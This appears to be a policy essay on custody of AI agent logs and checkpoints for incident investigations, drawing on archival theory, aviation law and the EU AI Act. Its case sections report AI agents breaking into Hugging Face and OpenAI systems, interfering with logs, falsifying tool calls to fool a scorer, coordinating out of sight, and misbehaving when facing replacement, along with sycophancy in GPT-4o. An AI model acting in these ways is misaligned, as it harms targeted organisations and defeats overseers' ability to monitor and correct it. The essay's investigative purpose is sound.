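F. Gerald Ham, an American archivist, argued in *Archival Strategies for the Post-Custodial Era* (1981) that archivists could no longer rely on collecting records in one building. There were too many records, and computers were scattering them across offices. In the post-custodial approach that grew out of this argument, creators keep their records and archivists oversee how they do it. One advantage for agent logs is that private messages and trade secrets stay where they are. But if the creator may be at fault, oversight is of little use unless the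 overseer can inspect the records without the creator's permission and forbid the creator to delete them.

The Australian archivist Frank Upward developed the records continuum model in the 1990s. In this model, people create a document, capture it as a record, organise it with an institution's other records, and make it available to society at large. Upward treated these as overlapping activities rather than successive stages, so archivists are involved from the start. A refund log, for example, can be both a working tool for the shop and potential evidence for a court as soon as the scaffold writes it. Under this model, it makes sense to decide who may read a log, who may delete it and who receives its hashes before the agent first runs, and these decisions matter more than where the log is physically stored.

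Duranti defended the older view, arguing that creators could not be relied on to protect the evidence of their own conduct, so records should pass to an archive with no stake in their content. The InterPARES researchers later built this into their idea of a trusted custodian, who must have no reason to alter the records. After an incident, both the shop and the developer have such a reason.

All of these archivists would want someone to set the rules before an incident. But the Hugging Face investigation began with the company that held the evidence negotiating the terms after one.

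### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the three investigators back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, which OpenAI's staff collected, and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted.

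The investigators were to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for one of these questions, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three subjects that METR had said an investigation should cover: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies.

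OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It started with the day agents first gained administrator control of the software server and ended on 13 July because it saw no meaningful attack on Hugging Face after that. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they cover only 18 of the 74 days from 8 May, when an agent left the file, to OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven of those 18 days.

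METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Where OpenAI did so, they looked for wording to describe what was missing. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. But METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim extracts from reasoning traces, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others.

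METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits it used to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could do the analysis, raising its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. OpenAI also switched off the safety filters that had at first blocked the work.

### A good precedent, or too little independence?

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents, and its case is fairly strong. Though no law required it to, OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them over a thousand transcripts, and widened their access when they criticised the first selection.

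Critics mainly objected to OpenAI's control over the investigation. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. That description fits the transcripts but not the investigation's formal scope. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests, and argued for mandatory independent audits. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Others thought a report that the company could redact should not be called independent.

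METR gave these critics some support in a footnote. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, but an investigator with a legal right to the logs would not have had to consider future invitations.

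The limits on scope probably did more damage than the redactions. METR could say where important material was missing from its text, but it could not report on subjects it had never examined. Its report gives a detailed account of one message board over one week in July, but little indication of how much other activity there was. According to Blumenthal's letter, other researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site to communicate for weeks.

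### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic also agreed to an outside inquiry into its incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's July review had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the set in August, while preparing for the inquiry by assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. They then ran a much larger search, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look by Claude and found no other cases as serious.

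Having to hand over a complete set made Anthropic check whether the set was complete, which is a reason to give outsiders access even if they are not especially clever. The Next Web suggests that almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale, so an investigator could not expect it of an ordinary deployer.

Two reviews of Anthropic that METR published in the autumn concern other subjects, but they show how much the terms of outside review can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. The reviewers expected the terms to be different in future.

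METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much greater access for this assessment, but Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

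Greater access led to heavier redaction, probably because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. In incident investigations, reviewers should at a minimum have the right to disclose that material was redacted. Readers who know that evidence is missing can at least ask someone with legal powers to examine it.

In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident, the deployer was a public body. AISI had run the tests itself, so it did not depend on a developer for evidence of what the agents did. On 23 October, it published an independent report. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) appeared alongside it, covering the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions. Each party had something to answer for, AISI for leaving internet access on and Anthropic for its model's behaviour, but their interests differed, which makes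 the two accounts easier to trust than one alone.

### When Congress asks for the logs

In the OpenAI case, politicians also wanted the logs themselves. Representative Greg Casar's office complained in a letter of 10 August that OpenAI had not released them. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its conference presentation, its blog post and the outside assessments. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had "failed to release the logs", as his office wrote in a second letter. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and noted that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

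These letters could not force OpenAI to hand anything over. Fifteen states took the more practical step of telling OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. Demanding preservation is easier to justify than demanding disclosure, because preserving evidence exposes no secrets while access is still in dispute.

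Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Painter also described the agents' attempts to interfere with logs, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many incidents. If he is right, a duty to preserve logs will need to be paired with a duty to report incidents, because outsiders won't know to request the logs of incidents they haven't heard about.

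Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that humans keep the ability to inspect models' reasoning. He told senators that one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning that people could not fully understand. An investigator with perfect custody of such a reasoning trace might still be unable to use it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and product-liability law might cover the incident but clearer legislation would be better. Liability encourages companies to prevent harm, but it can also encourage them to keep fewer logs, unless the law requires the logs or lets a court infer that missing ones would have hurt the company's case.

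### What aviation does before investigators arrive

US aviation law covers this interval between an accident and an investigation. A federal regulation, 49 CFR 830.10, requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the cargo and mail, and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance, including flight and voice recorders. This duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of the material or releases it. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise.

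Nobody may move the wreckage in the meantime except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should, if possible, first sketch, photograph and take notes on how it lay.

The last rule would have suited OpenAI on 20 July, when its staff erased compromised machines. Copying each disk first would have been the equivalent of taking a photograph.

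The Board invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute technical staff, since they understand the aircraft best, but bars their lawyers and insurers from taking part. The Board sets the scope and writes the report. METR received similar technical help from OpenAI's researchers, but OpenAI made the final decision on scope.

Aviation law also limits how the evidence can be used. The Board cannot publish cockpit voice recordings, though it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. Courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Similar limits could make companies less afraid of an investigator reading customers' conversations and agents' reasoning traces.

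Parts of the comparison with air crashes fail. A crash is obvious, but a false police tip can go unnoticed for two months, so a duty to preserve the log that starts with the incident might start after the log has been deleted. Investigators also usually know where the wreckage is, while the evidence about an agent may be spread across four companies in three countries. Finally, the aviation preservation rule applies to the operator, and an equivalent for agents that applied only to deployers would miss the full reasoning trace and the checkpoint.

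### Benavides v. Tesla

A US lawsuit over a car crash shows what can happen when the manufacturer holds the crucial data. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

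Within minutes, the car had packaged its video and sensor data, sent them to Tesla's servers and removed its own copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the police and the victims' lawyers it did not have this data. An expert working for the victims later recovered traces on the car's Autopilot computer showing that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then located the file on its servers. The company said it had made a mistake and had not tried to hide anything.

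On 1 August 2025, a federal jury held Tesla one third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

Even if the mistake was innocent, the victims went for years without important evidence because the only complete copy belonged to the company they were suing. They succeeded because the car still held proof that the company's copy existed. A deployer can easily arrange to have similar proof. Developers' systems attach an identifier to each response, and a shop that stores those identifiers with its own log can later ask for particular records. The developer could still have deleted them, but would find it harder to claim that they never existed.

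### Four ways to arrange custody

The table compares the main options by whether the holder is independent, how many people see private data, how secure the logs are against theft, and whether trade secrets are safe.

| Arrangement | Independence | Privacy | Security | Trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the logs under a legal duty | Poor if the model is at fault | No extra copy, but one company holds many deployers' conversations | Usually strong defences around a very large target | Good |
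| The deployer keeps them | Poor if its instructions are at fault | Good, since customers already deal with it | Varies greatly | Poor if it receives full traces |
| An outside escrow company keeps a sealed copy | Good, if neither party controls its income | An extra copy, though the escrow cannot read it | Good, if the keys are elsewhere | Good until someone opens the copy |
| An investigating body takes custody after a serious incident | Best | Officials read a small number of logs closely | Few logs, but sensitive ones | Depends on confidentiality rules |

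A legal duty on the developer to keep the logs is the easiest option to introduce, because the developer already has them. It also covers records that nobody else has. But outsiders see only what the developer finds and hands over. METR had this problem when OpenAI's first selection of records left out most of the attack.

Leaving all the logs with the deployer works best where the deployer is competent and any fault is likely to lie in the model, as at AISI. A small shop is a worse custodian because it may have nobody who can secure the logs of an agent that has administrator passwords, and customers' complaints will often be about the shop itself.

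In software escrow, a third party holds a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. The shop could similarly encrypt each day's agent log, send it to an escrow company, and split the key into three shares, one each for the shop, the escrow company and a regulator. Any two shares would open the log. A thief who stole one share could not read the logs with it alone, and the shop could not stop the other two holders from opening them. But any two holders could also open logs together without a legitimate reason, so there should be rules on who may request access, and the escrow company should record every opening. The shop would also have to trust that the developer's summary was accurate, unless the full trace went into escrow as well.

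Funding is a harder problem, because an escrow company that depends on deployers for its fees has a reason to please them. A regulator could license escrow companies and assign them to deployers, or pay them from a levy on the whole industry. The same concern applies to the outside party that receives a log's hashes, so neither the shop nor the developer alone should own or choose it. A public body could do that job at low cost.

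Seizure by an investigating body is the most independent arrangement. It need not disrupt the company much, because investigators can take a verified copy of digital records while the company keeps working. The two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. They pointed out that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise for the technical side of the Hugging Face incident.

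There are serious objections to such a body. It would need staff whom AI companies pay very well, and its store of unreleased models' reasoning would attract foreign spies. Compulsion might also make companies less open about minor incidents and less willing to volunteer information. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and non-public information to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which described 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Aviation suggests that confidentiality can reduce this problem, but AI companies compete over the details an investigator would want, and airlines mostly do not.

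### Should companies have to publish?

Hugging Face has called for mandatory publication of agent traces. Anyone could then keep a copy, so no company could quietly change the traces later, and their integrity would not depend on the choice of custodian. Outsiders might also notice what a small team had missed, as the researchers who came across the German website did.

Publishing the traces would mainly harm people who had no say in the decision. Traces from the refund agent contain customers' complaints, and traces from the Hugging Face attack contain stolen credentials and working methods for breaking into systems. Removing this material takes time and judgement, and the company under suspicion would normally do it, so readers would again depend on that company. Developers would object that rivals could train their own models on published reasoning.

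Publishing logs after a serious incident makes most sense for test runs, where there are no customers to protect. Even then, an independent custodian should secure the full logs first, so that somebody can compare the published version against them. For ordinary deployments, a public notice of the incident, describing what evidence exists and who holds it, would give outsiders much of what they need at far less risk.

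### A division of custody for the shop

No single holder suits every log, and most incidents are too small to need an outside holder. For the £4,000 refund, the shop and the payment company can each keep their own records and compare them. They need only a contract that requires them and the developer to stop deleting records when any of the three reports a problem.

The maintenance agent justifies more safeguards. The shop could send a sealed copy of its logs to escrow every hour, and an investigating body could open the copies if customers' data leaked. The developer would have a separate legal duty to keep the full trace, the checkpoint and the relevant training records from the moment anyone notified it, whether or not it accepted that its model was to blame.

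The law would also have to define a serious incident, and it should not let the company concerned decide what counts as one. Reasonable triggers would be unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, physical injury, a large financial loss, or an agent's attempt to alter its own logs. An attempt to alter logs may cause no immediate harm, but it gives an investigator a strong reason to collect the remaining copies quickly, starting with those the agent could not reach.

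## What can a log prove once the model has changed?

Suppose the shop wants to find out why its maintenance agent deleted 340 photographs without comparing them. Staff plan to rerun the agent with and without the order to free 20 gigabytes, but the developer withdrew the agent's version of the model two weeks ago. The log still proves that the agent deleted the files without opening any of them. The shop will now find it much harder to establish whether the 20-gigabyte target was the reason.

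A historian can read the same words in a letter from 1922 as the person who received it. The letter doesn't contain the writer's character, and historians never expected an archive to supply that, but they can look for it in diaries, other letters and the memories of friends. A person's character also seldom changes overnight, but an agent's disposition depends on its checkpoint, system prompt and scaffold. A company can replace any of these in an afternoon without changing the product's name.

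The log therefore remains good evidence of what the agent did, but becomes weaker evidence of why. A reasoning trace can suggest a cause, though traces often leave out the real one. The best way to check a suspected cause is to remove it and run the agent again. Without the old system, the shop can only compare logs it already has. If it kept logs of 400 other clean-up jobs by the same version, half of them with a target, it could see whether the agent skipped comparisons more often when it had a target. But the shop probably set targets when its disks were fullest, and a full disk might itself have affected the agent's behaviour.

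Archivists could never file the writer along with the letter. A checkpoint is a file, so somebody can keep it with the log.

### One name, several systems

In the last week of April 2025, the name GPT-4o covered several different systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the update that made the model excessively flattering:

| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user of "GPT-4o" was talking to |
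|---|---|
| Until 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | The earlier or the updated version, as the update spread |
| 26–27 April | The updated version |
| Late on 27 April | The updated version with a revised system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Either version, during a rollback that took about 24 hours |
| From 29 April or so | The earlier version again |

A log entry marked "GPT-4o, 28 April" could have come from either version. Even if the entry named the version, a single transcript would explain little. If the model encouraged a user to act on an angry impulse, the cause might have been the update, the user's wording, information saved from earlier conversations, or chance. To see the effect of the update, investigators have to ask both versions the same questions many times.

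That comparison would still not explain why the updated version was different. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing this properly would require training several versions of the model, each leaving out one change. OpenAI's tests before the launch had missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

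The Grok case of May 2025 was simpler, because the change was in the system prompt. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. On 14 May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. According to Newsday, xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

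Someone reading only the public replies could not have told whether the cause was the prompt, the training data or a coordinated attack by users, and many of the replies were deleted within hours. A full log would have contained the new instruction, but one transcript would not have shown that the instruction was new, who had added it, or that the employee had bypassed xAI's review process. An investigator needs a change log with names and times to establish those facts.

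Timestamps can also be ambiguous. xAI said the change happened at about 3:15 a.m. "PST", but California was on daylight saving time (PDT). The two readings are an hour apart, so an investigator sorting Grok's replies into before and after the change would be unsure where to put an hour's worth of them. Recording times in UTC avoids this ambiguity.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This would give outsiders a dated history of the prompts, though they would have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use.

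### The questions METR could not put to the model

After the attack on Hugging Face, the model behind about 95% of the agents still existed, but nobody could use it. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down the work of that family of research models and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It found one more checkpoint from the family still running on 29 July, the day it agreed terms with METR. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model "from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model.

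METR was not sure why agents that falsified tool calls to fool the scorer they expected made little effort to falsify their reasoning, which the same scorer might also have read. Training might have taught the model that nobody grades its reasoning, or the agents might have got that idea from the paper describing the benchmark. With access to the model, researchers could have run it with and without the paper and compared the results.

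METR also found that agents readily accepted assignments from other agents on the message board. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, and OpenAI's report says it had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents. That training plausibly explains the behaviour, but a comparison with a checkpoint saved before it would be much better evidence. The lock was not the only obstacle to that comparison, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

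The researchers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, but it was a poor substitute for a model with different training. Even models from the same family can differ. OpenAI says one of the models that attacked its systems on 19 July belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

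OpenAI had good reason to lock the model, which had broken into OpenAI's own systems and another company's. It also preserved the evidence by moving the checkpoints to restricted storage, removing the copies from their original locations and beginning to replace the encryption keys. But it did not provide a safe way for investigators to run the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes for serious incidents, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface with technical support. Investigators would have to run the same version of the model in the same software environment as in the incident. The test machines for this model should not be connected to any shared server, since agents had used one to escape the previous test environment.

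### Why a saved checkpoint gives no exact replay

Even with the right checkpoint, a rerun will rarely match the original. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should remove the randomness.

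In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports the results of giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

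The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

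Thinking Machines fixed this by making the order of additions the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A developer might accept that delay for high-risk agents. But using the fixed method only for the rerun would not recover the original answer, which came from a server with a varying load. A different chip or software version can also change the numbers, so a checkpoint loaded on new hardware ten years later may not reproduce its old answers even with the fixed method.

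An agent's surroundings change too. By the time of the rerun, the web pages it read may have different content and the payment company may have changed its interface. In the Hugging Face case, each agent was also responding to messages from hundreds of others.

The log can solve part of this problem. An investigator can give the model the recorded transcript up to the moment before the mistake, so that it sees the pages and error messages as they were, and have it choose the next step repeatedly. For the maintenance agent, the shop would stop the transcript just before the second deletion command and count how often the model deletes the 340 files without opening them. The method works only until the model does something new. If it opens a file that the original agent never opened, the log doesn't contain the file's contents, and the investigator needs a working copy of the server.

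### What a hundred reruns can show

Since no rerun is an exact replay, reruns are useful mainly for estimating how often something happens. If an agent makes a mistake in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean reruns, the bound is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher than that, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. A quick approximation is 3/n. The table applies the formula to the refund agent, which completes 95,000 runs a year:

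| Reruns without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the rate | Mistakes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,200 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 940 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 280 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95 |

If a company reran its agent 100 times and could not reproduce the fault, that would show very little. If the refund agent paid out £4,000 instead of £40 in one run out of fifty, 100 reruns would have a 13% chance of missing the fault, and they would usually miss a much rarer one.

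Checking a repair takes even more runs, because the failure rates of the old and repaired systems are both uncertain. Suppose the old system fails in six of 100 reruns and the repaired system in one of 100. Even if the two were equally likely to fail, a result at least this favourable to the repair would happen about 6% of the time.

These figures assume that the reruns are independent and resemble real use. A hundred reruns of one customer's message measure how the agent handles that message, but a differently worded complaint may have a different failure rate. The model may also behave better if something in the copied environment shows that the run is a test.

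### Archivists and objects that keep changing

Long before AI agents, archivists had begun working on digital objects that change over time. In the 2000s, the InterPARES 2 project studied interactive and dynamic systems such as digital artworks and online maps. One case was a map that the city of Vancouver kept up to date. When staff replaced old data with new, they could lose the record of what an official had seen on the map when making a decision.

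A record is supposed to have fixed form and stable content, which would exclude most such systems. The InterPARES 2 researchers therefore introduced the idea of bounded variability. An object can vary and still count as a record if fixed rules limit the variation, so that the same query always produces the same result. The shop's order database could meet this test if it kept every old value with its date. A query for the delivery date it held on 20 March would then always return the same answer.

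An agent fails the test of always giving the same answer to the same question, since even at a temperature of zero one question can produce 80 different answers. A looser rule might require only that the same question always produce the same range of answers with the same probabilities. A checkpoint with a complete configuration record would come close to meeting this rule, but an archivist would need hundreds of reruns to confirm it.

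InterPARES 2 also recognised records that guide or carry out future actions, as well as those that document past ones. It called a record instructive if it tells somebody how to do something, as a musical score does, and enabling if it is software that carries out the action. By these definitions, a system prompt is instructive, a scaffold is enabling, and a checkpoint is arguably enabling too. That gives an archivist grounds for keeping a checkpoint as evidence, when a computer department might treat it as old equipment. It leaves open how long to keep the checkpoint and who will still be able to run it.

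More recently, archival researchers have borrowed the term "paradata" for documenting AI processes from survey research, where it means data about how researchers collected their answers, such as how often an interviewer had to call. In AI, it covers the procedures and tools that produced a record and the people responsible for them. For the refund agent, it would include who approved the system prompt, why the shop chose that model, what tests it ran and which faults it already knew about. Paradata would also have identified the person who changed the prompt in the Grok case and preserved the expert testers' doubts in the GPT-4o case.

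Paradata is easy to keep and remains readable after the model has gone, but it contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down. A file about the maintenance agent might explain why the shop set a target of 20 gigabytes, but nobody could use it to find out how the model would have behaved without that target.

### What to save with each run

For the refund run of 20 March, the configuration record might look like this:

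| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact dated version, and a hash of the weights if the developer supplies one |
| System prompt | Version number and hash, with the full text stored once per version |
| Scaffold | Version of the code |
| Tools | Name and version of each, and what the agent had permission to do |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, limit on the number of steps |
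| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and the £50 approval rule |
| Computing environment | Type of chip, version of the software that ran the model, whether it used a fixed order of additions |
| Time | Start and end, in UTC |

At 2 kilobytes per run, a million runs a year would take up 2 gigabytes. But the shop can't see everything in the table. Developers often offer a general model name that always leads to the newest version, and a shop that uses one may not know when the model changes. It should ask for a dated version wherever one exists. The developer should also attach to each response an identifier that changes whenever the checkpoint or the software behind it does.

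The change log connects each configuration with the next. Each entry should state what changed, when, why, who approved it and which tests were run. The log should also cover emergency repairs, such as OpenAI's late-night edit of 27 April, because they change the system that investigators want to study.

Developers should keep every checkpoint they deploy for at least as long as anyone must keep the logs of agents built on it. If a shop keeps its maintenance logs for seven years and the developer keeps the checkpoint for one, then for the last six years the shop can read the logs but cannot test them against the checkpoint. A legal hold on a log should also cover the checkpoint. A shorter period, such as two years, might be enough for checkpoints saved during training, as long as the developer keeps at least one from before and one from after each major stage.

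The developer also has to save the software needed to run the checkpoint, and to check now and then that it still works. Before retiring a model, the developer could run a fixed set of a few thousand prompts and keep the answers. Anyone who loaded the model later could rerun the prompts to see whether it still behaved the same way. If nobody could load it, the answers would at least be a record of how it responded to those prompts.

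### Cheap to store, expensive to keep safe

The weights themselves take up surprisingly little room:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 TB

Storing a trillion-parameter model costs $50 a month, or $4,200 over seven years, at the price of $25 per terabyte per month assumed earlier for logs. Storing two hundred checkpoints from its training would cost $10,000 a month, a small sum for a company that can afford to train such a model. Checkpoints that allow training to resume are several times larger because they contain more than the weights.

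Running an old model is a bigger expense. Just holding 2 TB of weights in memory would take at least eleven chips with 192 GB each, and engineers would have to maintain software that nobody else uses. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. An archive could spend much less by starting a model only when investigators need it, as long as somebody had preserved the right software.

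The security risk of keeping a retired model is harder to estimate. Someone who steals a checkpoint gets the model itself and can remove its safeguards, whereas a stolen log exposes only one agent's history. Security staff also tend to watch retired models less closely. The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights, keeping them offline and requiring two people to unlock them. These measures slow access to the model, but the delay matters little in an investigation that will last weeks.

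The models that investigators most want to examine are also the most dangerous to keep. Destroying OpenAI's research model would prevent anyone from stealing it or accidentally setting it loose again. But its behaviour could persist in other models. OpenAI had already derived some from it, and METR did not have the scope to examine whether it had influenced public models indirectly, for instance by generating their training data. Researchers would want the original for comparison when checking whether a later model has inherited the behaviour. Keeping it offline is therefore probably better than destroying it, unless the developer cannot secure it.

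### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*). The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gives four reasons: some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences. Preserved weights would also help with incident investigations, though Anthropic does not mention this use.

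The promise has gaps for an investigator. It does not cover checkpoints from training, or old system prompts and scaffolds, and it gives outsiders no right of access. It also does not define "significant internal use". OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model in the Hugging Face case, so a similar promise by OpenAI might not have covered that model. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, and if the company fails, its computers and files may go to creditors.

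Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. A model's interview answers are weak evidence of how it would act with a server password, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that the context of the interview can bias them. Continued access to the model is more useful. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request, so someone investigating an old incident with Opus 3 could still test it. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

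Less is publicly known about other developers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Other companies may keep their old weights without saying so, since weights are cheap to store and useful for research, but an investigator cannot rely on that. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep a copy.

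### Article 73(6) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act helps preserve this evidence after a serious incident involving a high-risk system. The provider must report the incident to the authorities and then investigate it. Under paragraph 6 of the Act's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents repeats this rule. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, ten if somebody may have died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

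The rule requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for permission or keep a copy of the old system. It also covers only investigations that alter the system, so a provider could argue that an urgent repair is not an investigation. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on 27 April and xAI's correction of Grok were both urgent repairs, and neither chatbot would necessarily have counted as high-risk.

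It is also unclear how far the rule applies yet. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 73 may have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

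A provider can meet the purpose of the rule without leaving a dangerous system running. It can stop the agent, save the checkpoint, prompt, scaffold and configuration record, inform the authorities, and then repair the system. If people are at immediate risk, it can repair the live system at once, provided it has already saved the old version. For most agents, the developer will already have the checkpoint, so only the deployer's later changes need to be copied quickly.
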